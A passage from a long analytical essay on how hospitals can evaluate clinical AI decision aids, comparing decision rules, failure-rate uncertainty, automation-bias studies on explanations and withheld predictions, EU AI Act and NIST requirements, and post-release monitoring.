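| Average accuracy | 79.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 84.2% |
| Expected harm per 1,000 cases | 970 | 1,734 | 918 | 949 |
| Largest fall in any stratum | None | 40 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of cases | 16.2 | 34.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 |

The accuracy rule picks the bold label, the expected-harm rule picks the small label, the margin rule picks the label on request, and the worst-cases rule picks using no AI.

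The small label shows why the rules give different results. In 1,000 cases, it prevents 102 errors in successful cases and 15 in struggling ones, but adds four in failing cases. The expected-harm rule counts all of these changes, and the benefit slightly outweighs the harm. The margin rule depends only on the eight-point fall in failing cases, however rare those are. The worst-cases rule leaves out most of the 102 prevented errors because they are too minor to be among the worst 50 cases.

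Three of the rules also depend on numbers that someone has to choose. With a margin of ten points instead of five, the margin rule would pick the small label, and with a margin of zero it would reject every display. If the hospital looked at the worst 1% of cases, all four options would tie, because each produces at least ten severe errors per 1,000 cases. The expected-harm rule treats a severe error as 50 times as bad as an ordinary one. It would switch to the label on request if that figure were above about 60, and to no AI if it were above 71.

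### When the failure rate is uncertain

An enriched test can show how nurses react when the AI fails, but not how often it will fail on the ward. The next table gives the expected harm per 1,000 cases for several failure rates, with struggling cases fixed at 10% and nurses behaving as before:

| Share of failing cases | No AI | Bold label | Small label | Label on request | Lowest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
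| 2% | 676 | 835 | 500 | 623 | Small label |
| 5% | 970 | 1,734 | 918 | 949 | Small label |
| 6.5% | 1,117 | 2,183 | 1,127 | 1,112 | Label on request |
| 8% | 1,264 | 2,633 | 1,336 | 1,275 | No AI |

The small label does the least harm if the AI fails in less than about 6% of cases, and using no AI is best if it fails in more than about 7%. If the hospital tested the AI on 200 typical cases and found ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 2.4% to 9%, a range in which each of the three options could be best. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side of 5% would take about 1,800 cases. Staff would only have to run the AI on these cases and mark where it fails, without recruiting nurses to judge them.

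A vendor's failure rate may be wrong for a hospital even if the vendor measured it precisely. Suppose the AI fails on 3% of ordinary patients and 15% of patients with several illnesses. If 10% of patients in the vendor's test had several illnesses, the overall failure rate was 4.2%. In a hospital where 40% of patients have several illnesses, the rate is 7.8%, and the best choice changes from the small label to no AI. Hospitals should measure the failure rate on their own patients, or at least recalculate it for their own mix of patients.

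A hospital can use the expected-harm rule without knowing the exact failure rate. As long as nurses' behaviour doesn't change, harm rises linearly with the failure rate, so only the average of the plausible rates matters. A hospital that considered 2%, 5% and 8% equally likely would make the same choice as one that knew the rate was 5%. The harm from a wrong choice can also differ between the options. If the hospital chooses the small label and the rate turns out to be 8%, it causes 72 more units of harm per 1,000 cases than it would have without the AI. If it rejects the AI and the rate turns out to be 2%, it misses the chance to reduce harm by 176 units.

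### Strict limits or expected harm

The main objection to a strict limit on losses in failing cases is that it can reject a tool that prevents more harm than it causes. If the AI in the example failed in only 1% of cases, the small label would reduce expected harm from 578 to 361 units per 1,000 cases. The margin rule would still reject the small label because of the same eight-point fall. The hospital would instead use the label on request, with 515 units of expected harm. Harm to patients from errors that the small label would have prevented matters as much as harm from following it.

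A strict limit would also exclude many of the tools researchers have tested. The AI for diseases of the voice box raised doctors' accuracy by about seven points on average but lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, so a limit of five points would exclude it. A limit of zero would exclude almost any tool whose advice people follow, because some people will follow it when it is wrong.

Supporters of strict limits can reply that an expected-harm calculation is only as good as its inputs. The failure rate and the harm of an error are both uncertain, and a vendor or manager who wants the tool deployed can choose favourable values. In the example, the calculation favours the small label if a severe error counts as 50 times as bad as an ordinary one, but favours using no AI if it counts as 75 times as bad.

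Another objection to an expected-harm rule is that it lets small benefits to many patients outweigh severe harm to a few. If an AI keeps missing the same kind of patient, as the X-ray model did with untreated collapsed lungs, those few may belong to a group that gains little from the tool. The rule could give their harm extra weight, but somebody would have to choose that weight too.

Strict limits also depend on estimates. Suppose the label on request lowers accuracy in failing cases from 80% to 78%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is smaller than five points, testers would need about 2,300 independent decisions on failing cases with the label and another 2,300 without it. Few tests are that large, so the hospital has to choose between passing a display when its estimated loss is below five points, which will approve some dangerous displays, and passing it only when the whole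 confidence interval is below five points, which will reject many safe ones.

*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the EU's idea of acceptable remaining risk to the principle from safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the hospital could not approve the small label on a favourable total alone. It would first have to ask whether it could reduce the harm in failing cases at a reasonable cost, for instance by changing the display.

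A sensible way to combine the two approaches is to calculate expected harm over the whole range of plausible failure rates and plausible values for the harm assigned to each outcome. If the tool reduces harm throughout that range, a strict limit would mostly prevent the hospital from helping patients. If it reduces harm in only part of the range, a limit is easier to justify because it gives up little expected benefit. At a failure rate of 5%, for example, choosing the label on request over the small label adds only 31 units of harm per 1,000 cases, about 3%, and reduces severe errors from 14 to 11.

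### Whether a more accurate AI settles the matter

A better AI fails less often, but people may check it less. The size of the improvement partly determines which effect is larger.

Suppose the hospital uses the small label and the share of failing cases falls from 5% to 1%. Before the improvement, nurses made 14 severe errors per 1,000 cases. Afterwards there are only ten failing cases per 1,000, so nurses would make fewer severe errors even if they got every one of those cases wrong. If the share falls only to 4%, there are 40 failing cases per 1,000, and a drop in nurses' accuracy in those cases from 72% to 65% is enough to bring severe errors back to 14.

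The hospital also has to compare the better AI with having no AI. At a failure rate of 1%, the small label does less harm than no AI as long as nurses are still right in more than about 29% of failing cases. They were right in 72% before, so they could become much less careful before the label did more harm than having no AI. This assumes that the remaining failures are no more serious than the old ones. If an update mostly removes minor failures, the average harm per failure will rise, and nurses will have to be right more often for the label to break even.

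A more accurate AI is easier to justify deploying, especially if it is much more accurate, but the hospital still needs to know how people respond when the AI fails.

### A simulation of nurses using AI

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to calculate how accurate an AI has to be for nurses to use it safely. The paper's joint model is:

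*Joint error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)*

The joint error of the nurse and the AI is R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p), where A is the AI's accuracy, R is reliance (the probability that the nurse follows the AI), and p is the nurse's accuracy when she decides for herself. The first term is the chance that she follows the AI and it is wrong, and the second is the chance that she overrides it and is wrong herself. If the AI is right 90% of the time, and the nurse follows it 80% of the time and is right 80% of the time on her own, the joint error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 12%.

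Tajima reports that when novices do complex tasks, the AI has to be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%, and at least 78% accurate to keep them below 20%. These thresholds come from a simpler model with only the first term, which amounts to assuming that nurses are always right when they override the AI. In the joint model, the thresholds rise to about 92% and 82% if nurses working alone are right 60% of the time.

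One could estimate the main thresholds closely without a simulation. If people followed all the advice, the AI would need to be 90% accurate for an error rate of 10% and 80% accurate for an error rate of 20%. The simulated novices follow about 94% of the advice at the stricter threshold, so the accuracy required there is only slightly below 90%.

This also means the novices would meet the 10% target while being right in only about 6% of failing cases. A hospital that approved an AI because it was 89% accurate would again be relying on an average.

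### What the simulation assumes

In the main model, nurses are as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. Suppose instead that the nurse in the 12% example follows 85% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice. Her overall reliance is still 80%, but the joint error falls to 7.5%, and her accuracy in failing cases rises from 16% to 52%. When Tajima had simulated novices follow wrong advice half as often, the accuracy the AI needed for the 20% target fell from 0.78 to 0.52. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how often people reject wrong advice, which a hospital can only learn by testing them.

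The figures for reliance come from lay people, not nurses. Tajima took nine data points from three experiments in which 3,502 people, recruited online, predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Seven of the nine points were read by eye from published graphs. The effects of experience and task complexity are Tajima's own assumptions, but the paper shows that moderate changes to them make little difference to the results.

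The experiments also measured reliance mostly by how often people agreed with the AI, so the model counts some decisions as reliance even though people would have made them without the AI.

Tajima estimates that people's reliance on an AI rises by only about two points for every ten-point rise in its accuracy. In the model, errors therefore fall steadily as the AI improves, with no "dangerous middle" where a better AI does more harm because people check it less. But the estimated slope (0.201) is steeper than the slope in any of the three experiments taken separately (0.023, 0.037 and 0.158), so part of it must reflect differences between the experiments. This makes the estimate weak evidence about how people react when an AI improves.

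The joint model illustrates how under-reliance can limit the benefit of a better AI. Experienced nurses doing simple tasks would override even a perfect AI about 43% of the time. If they were right 80% of the time on their own, 8.6% of decisions would still be wrong. If they were right 70% of the time or less, no AI could bring the error rate below 10%.

Tajima also compares the thresholds with an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.7 for language models on complex clinical tasks. That range comes from two 2024 studies, so it is out of date. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says that meeting one does not justify deployment without testing nurses. A hospital could use the formula to see which quantities matter, but should replace the assumed values with its own measurements for right and wrong advice.

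### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not specify how well people must perform when the AI fails. Article 14, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These are conditions for good oversight, but a nurse who is able to override a label can still follow it when it is wrong.

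For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 prohibits an organisation from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. In the face-matching experiment, people who were told that the AI was 95% accurate were wrong on 27% of the pairs it misjudged. If their errors were independent, two such people would both be wrong on about 7% of those pairs. The true figure would probably be higher, because both would see the same difficult photographs and the same wrong advice. The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

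*Article 9*, in the European Commission's text, sets the rules on testing. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figures and does not specify which of the four decision rules to use. Testing must also ensure that the system meets the other requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. Arguably, a provider can't show that a system meets Article 14 without testing whether people notice and correct the AI's errors. However, the text does not explicitly require such testing, and a provider could argue that a suitable display and instructions are enough.

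Article 9 also requires providers to keep reviewing risks throughout the system's life, using data collected after it goes on the market. These reviews could correct a failure rate that was estimated too low before deployment, provided the data record when the AI was wrong and what people did.

These requirements do not apply yet. The amending regulation (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where other EU law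 gives equal or better protection.

### What US guidance recommends

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups its recommended actions under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and says these actions are not a checklist, so an AI can't pass or fail the framework.

Some of the supporting material does deal with human performance. NIST's guidance on oversight, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5*, describes it as vitally important to evaluate how well oversight procedures work in high-stakes settings before using an AI there. For generative AI, myctrl.tools' *MAP-3* recommends monitoring the outcomes when people and AI work together, and keeping tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of the AI's capabilities. Separate tests help to show whether the person or the AI needs to improve, but an organisation that ran only those two tests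 would miss how the AI changes people's decisions.

The Ohio State researchers criticise NIST's framework and Article 14 in AI Frontiers because they call for human oversight but "stop short of examining how AI shapes human decision-making". This is fair to Article 14 but a little harsh on NIST, whose guidance recommends evaluating whether oversight works. Neither recommends or requires that organisations report human performance separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

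NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general. The draft keeps the four functions.

The FDA's guidance on software that marks abnormalities in medical images is closer to what a hospital needs, because it recommends comparing doctors with and without the device. But it covers only one kind of software, and a manufacturer who follows its advice on choosing cases may include few that the device gets wrong and learn little about how doctors respond to errors.

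Meeting these official requirements therefore doesn't answer the hospital's question. As a condition of purchase, a hospital can require the vendor to report how many decisions were right and wrong in each stratum, with and without the AI. It should also write down its decision rule, margin and harm weights before it sees those numbers. Otherwise, someone who already wants the small label can set the margin at ten points after learning that the label loses eight.

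## Changing the system and testing it again

Suppose the hospital rejects the small label because it lowers nurses' accuracy in failing cases from 80% to 72%. The designer adds a reminder to check the patient's chart. In a new test, accuracy in failing cases returns to 80%, but it falls by two points in all other cases because nurses now second-guess good advice too. If 5% of cases are failing ones, the reminder prevents four severe errors in 1,000 cases and adds 19 less serious ones. The reminder is worthwhile if a severe error is more than about five times as bad as a less serious one. The tester needs results for both groups to make this comparison, because a test of only the failing cases would miss the 19 added errors, and average accuracy would show only that total errors had risen.

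A fix can also reduce one kind of error and leave another as common as before, as happened when researchers stopped an AI from showing its wrong predictions.

### Withholding doubtful advice

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 US clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none of them. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians had to make three separate decisions for every patient.

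Each clinician judged nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI gave each of the three conditions a score from 0 to 100. Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones, after confirming that they understood the message to mean neither yes nor no.

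| | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the AI was mostly wrong** | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Where the AI was mostly right** | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, despite what they had confirmed. Conditions with a score may also have come to mind more easily. The researchers point out that in respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

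The evidence for this shift is good but not conclusive. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the researchers had chosen diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome. Withholding brought clinicians' accuracy back to 62%, compared with 63% when they worked alone, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. Clinicians also always did the unaided cases first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of any difference between those cases and the later ones.

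Developers usually evaluate the effect of withholding predictions by simulation. They collect people's unaided decisions and the AI's predictions separately, then use the unaided decision wherever the system would have withheld a prediction. Here, a simulation would have put accuracy at 62% and missed treatments at 31% for the withheld predictions, because those are the unaided figures. Its estimate of unnecessary treatments would have been about right, but its estimate of missed treatments would have been wrong. A simulation can't detect how people react when a prediction is withheld, because the people who supplied the decisions never experienced that.

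Average accuracy would also have hidden the problem. The AI was mostly wrong on 28 of its 135 predictions. With those proportions, accuracy is about 73% for clinicians alone, 75% when they see every prediction and 77% when the harmful ones are withheld. A hospital might reasonably choose to withhold harmful predictions based on these figures, but it should know that clinicians would miss more treatments where the AI shows no prediction. It could then test a different message, such as a reminder that the condition still needs assessing.

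The study also gave withholding an unrealistic advantage. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they hid were right. A real system has to rely on something like its own confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI that checked facts in 1,918 sentences and was right on 87.7% of them. They handed the 280 sentences on which it was least confident to people, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. But the AI had been right on 60.5% of those 280. These figures imply that the handover included about 111 of the AI's 236 errors and that no person would have checked the other 125.

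### Explanations

Explanations are a popular remedy because they seem to help people notice when the AI is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. The gains from a diagnosis with little or no explanation (5.0 points) and from a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

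Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that explanations help doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong one about 30% of the time with a step-by-step explanation, and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. The step-by-step version was also right slightly more often (80% of cases against 75%). The clearest result for wrong advice is that radiologists shown a ranked list gave the AI's first choice 63% to 80% of the time. A hospital that switched to lists to encourage doctors to consider alternatives could make over-reliance much worse.

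The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Also highlighting the parts of the image behind the prediction brought accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

The same kind of explanation can work well on one task and badly on another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles and logic questions with advice that was wrong four times in ten. Some people saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, and others saw it with a probability for each option:

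| Task | AI's advice | People's accuracy with an explanation | People's accuracy with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Right | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Visual puzzles | Wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Right | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Logic questions | Wrong | 47.5% | 35.0% |

This is probably because people can check a written argument against a written question more easily than they can verify a fluent description of a visual pattern. The puzzle results are weak evidence, because each group had only 20 people and the differences between formats were not significant. The two formats also used different AI models, which may have made different mistakes. The advantage of explanations on the logic questions is much clearer, but even there people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

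### Evidence for and against

An AI can set out the arguments for and against several answers instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people reporting illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants chose which provision of German law a post violated. A conventional assistant highlighted one provision and gave a short reason, while an evaluative assistant listed arguments for and against the candidate provisions without highlighting any. Each group had 150 people, and everyone with an assistant received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

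When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people with the evaluative assistant chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of those with the conventional one. This is a large effect, especially since the evaluative assistant also gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the right one. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. It was smaller when the wrong provision was irrelevant, because people with the conventional assistant already rejected many irrelevant suggestions.

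When the AI was right, accuracy was 82.0% with the evaluative assistant and 86.7% with the conventional one. The difference was not significant, but the true loss could still be more than five points. People also took longer with the evaluative assistant, with a median of 236 seconds against 204.

If the 4.7-point loss is real, the better choice depends on how often the AI fails. The evaluative assistant gains 28 points when the AI is wrong, so the two assistants are equally accurate on average if the AI fails in about 14% of cases (4.7 ÷ 32.7). If it fails less often, the conventional assistant is more accurate on average, and the evaluative one is the better choice only if errors are more serious in the cases where the AI fails.

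Better choices of provision did not lead to milder penalties. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, 91.7% of people with the evaluative assistant chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of people with the other assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. Sekwenz and colleagues also had a group without AI, but they compare accuracy only between the two assistants, so their results do not show whether the evaluative assistant's wrong advice still made people less accurate than they would have been without AI.

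The ranked diagnoses in the radiology study also showed alternatives, but they increased over-reliance. One difference is that a ranked list still recommends its first item, so leaving out the recommendation may matter more than showing several options.

Jain and colleagues found something similar when they compared nine forms of assistance on the sentences their AI was unsure about. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw only search results and quotations from web pages, and not the verdict itself, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

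When the researchers repeated the test, showing the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now lowered overall accuracy. They had recruited from the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may not fully explain that rise, because some of the weaker workers may have dropped out. In either case, the assistance stopped helping after the people changed, so a hospital should repeat its tests when its staff change as well as when its software does.

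### Asking for a judgement first

If people have to decide before they see the AI's advice, they should form and keep some right answers they would otherwise never have reached. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. But in the experiment on rearrest predictions described earlier, deciding first made people slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

Deciding first can also leave people too attached to their first answer. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. They rejected a lot of good advice, even though they had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch. The explanation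 made them more confident without making them more accurate. Nobody saw the advice straight away, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first helped.

### Systems that criticise a plan

An AI can also comment on a person's plan after they have made it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a system like this called AI Consult. A language model reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

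*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the system over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed some of the records and found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the language model.

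*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. Experts rated the written diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the system, but any benefit to patients was too small for the trial to establish.

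Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged about 92% safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. Because most of the alerts were appropriate, under-reliance was probably a bigger problem than over-reliance. The sample contained only 42 bad alerts, so an estimate of how often clinicians follow bad alerts would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if all 42 were counted.

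In principle, criticism should replace less of a person's judgement than a recommendation does, because the person has to form a plan first. Neither Penda study tested this, since both compared using the system with using no AI. Criticism also shares a weakness with withholding, because a clinician may take a green light to mean that the plan is safe. Testers need cases where the plan is dangerous but the system raises no alert.

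### Whether patching is enough

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in AI Frontiers that fixing the software after a test reveals a failure is not enough. No test finds every failure, and a fix can introduce new ones, so they want evaluations to focus on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

The respiratory-failure study supports them on one point. Even when the system withheld every wrong prediction, clinicians missed more treatments than they did without AI.

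Penda's experience is more mixed. During testing, engineers found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, which trapped clinicians in a series of pop-ups. They changed the trigger to prevent this, which was a clear improvement and a better solution than any amount of training. Penda also found that the system raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories, and made the threshold more lenient. This reduced interruptions, but it may also leave a dangerous gap without a red alert.

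The numerical case for patching is also stronger than the argument suggests. With the small label, nurses made 14 severe errors in the 50 failing cases per 1,000. Suppose a patch corrects 30 of those failures and creates five new ones, leaving 25. If nurses' accuracy in failing cases stays at 72%, severe errors fall to seven. Without the patch, the hospital would have to raise that accuracy to 86% to achieve the same reduction, and few of the changes described above have had so large an effect.

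The five new failures still deserve special attention because the AI used to get these cases right, so nurses may have learned to trust it on similar patients. Testers can find these failures by running the old and new versions on the same cases and listing those that went from right to wrong. They should then test people on these cases and on new cases the developers did not use to make the patch.

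It is therefore better to both patch the system and help people recover from its failures. Patching reduces only the failures that testers know about, and the only protection against the rest is a person who notices them. The best way to tell whether a change has helped is to randomly assign people to the old version, the new version or no AI, and compare the groups in every stratum. Without the unaided group, a hospital could learn that the new version is safer than the old one, but not whether it is safe enough to use.

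### Measuring after release

Even a careful test covers only the patients, staff and software of the time, so after release a hospital can review a random sample of real decisions. Penda did this with an earlier version of its system, which gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. Reviewers examined 100 visits and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. This was reassuring, but the system could still have given harmful advice in up to about 3% of visits. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day and clinicians used that version in about 60% of visits, so a 3% rate would mean harmful advice for about 18 patients a day.

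A purely random sample contains few failures. Reviewers can add cases where the person overruled the AI, where the AI was unsure, or where the patient later got worse, but they then have to weight the results, as with any enriched test set. They should also sample cases in which the AI raised no alarm, because a review of red alerts, like the one in the Penda trial, can't reveal dangers the system missed. Where possible, reviewers should judge each case before they see the AI's advice, so that it doesn't mislead them as it misled the clinician.

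To notice new failures, the hospital can track the AI's failure rate over time. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, recommends watching for changes in performance and deciding in advance what will trigger retraining. Suppose the hospital checks 200 random cases a month, expects the AI to fail in 5% of them, and investigates if it finds 17 or more failures. If the failure rate stayed at 5%, chance would trigger an investigation about once in 40 months. If the rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would have about a four in five chance of noticing within a month. If it rose only to 6%, that chance would be about one in ten. The small label stopped being the least harmful option above roughly 6%, so the hospital would need a larger sample or several months of data to detect the change that matters to its decision.

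Simple counts can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* warns that a fall in prescribing can look like safer care when patients are going without treatment they need. Hospitals should therefore track missed treatments as well as unnecessary ones. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the first study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that don't set off an alert. Incident reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

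None of these methods shows directly how people respond when the AI is wrong, because real failures are rare and reviewers may find them late or not at all. This can be measured by inserting known test cases, as the researchers did when they hid extra mammograms in a hospital's normal work. A hospital could give each of its 20 radiologists one image a month on which the AI is known to fail. It would collect 240 decisions a year, enough to notice a large decline in the group's performance, but only 12 per radiologist, too few to judge individuals. Someone who got nine of the 12 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

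Inserted cases take time away from real patients. Staff also need to know that some cases are tests, which may make them more careful with all of them. That is good for patients but makes the results less representative of hospitals that don't run such tests. Because someone has to choose the cases, they can only contain kinds of failure the hospital already knows about, so the hospital has to keep adding new kinds as its reviews uncover them.
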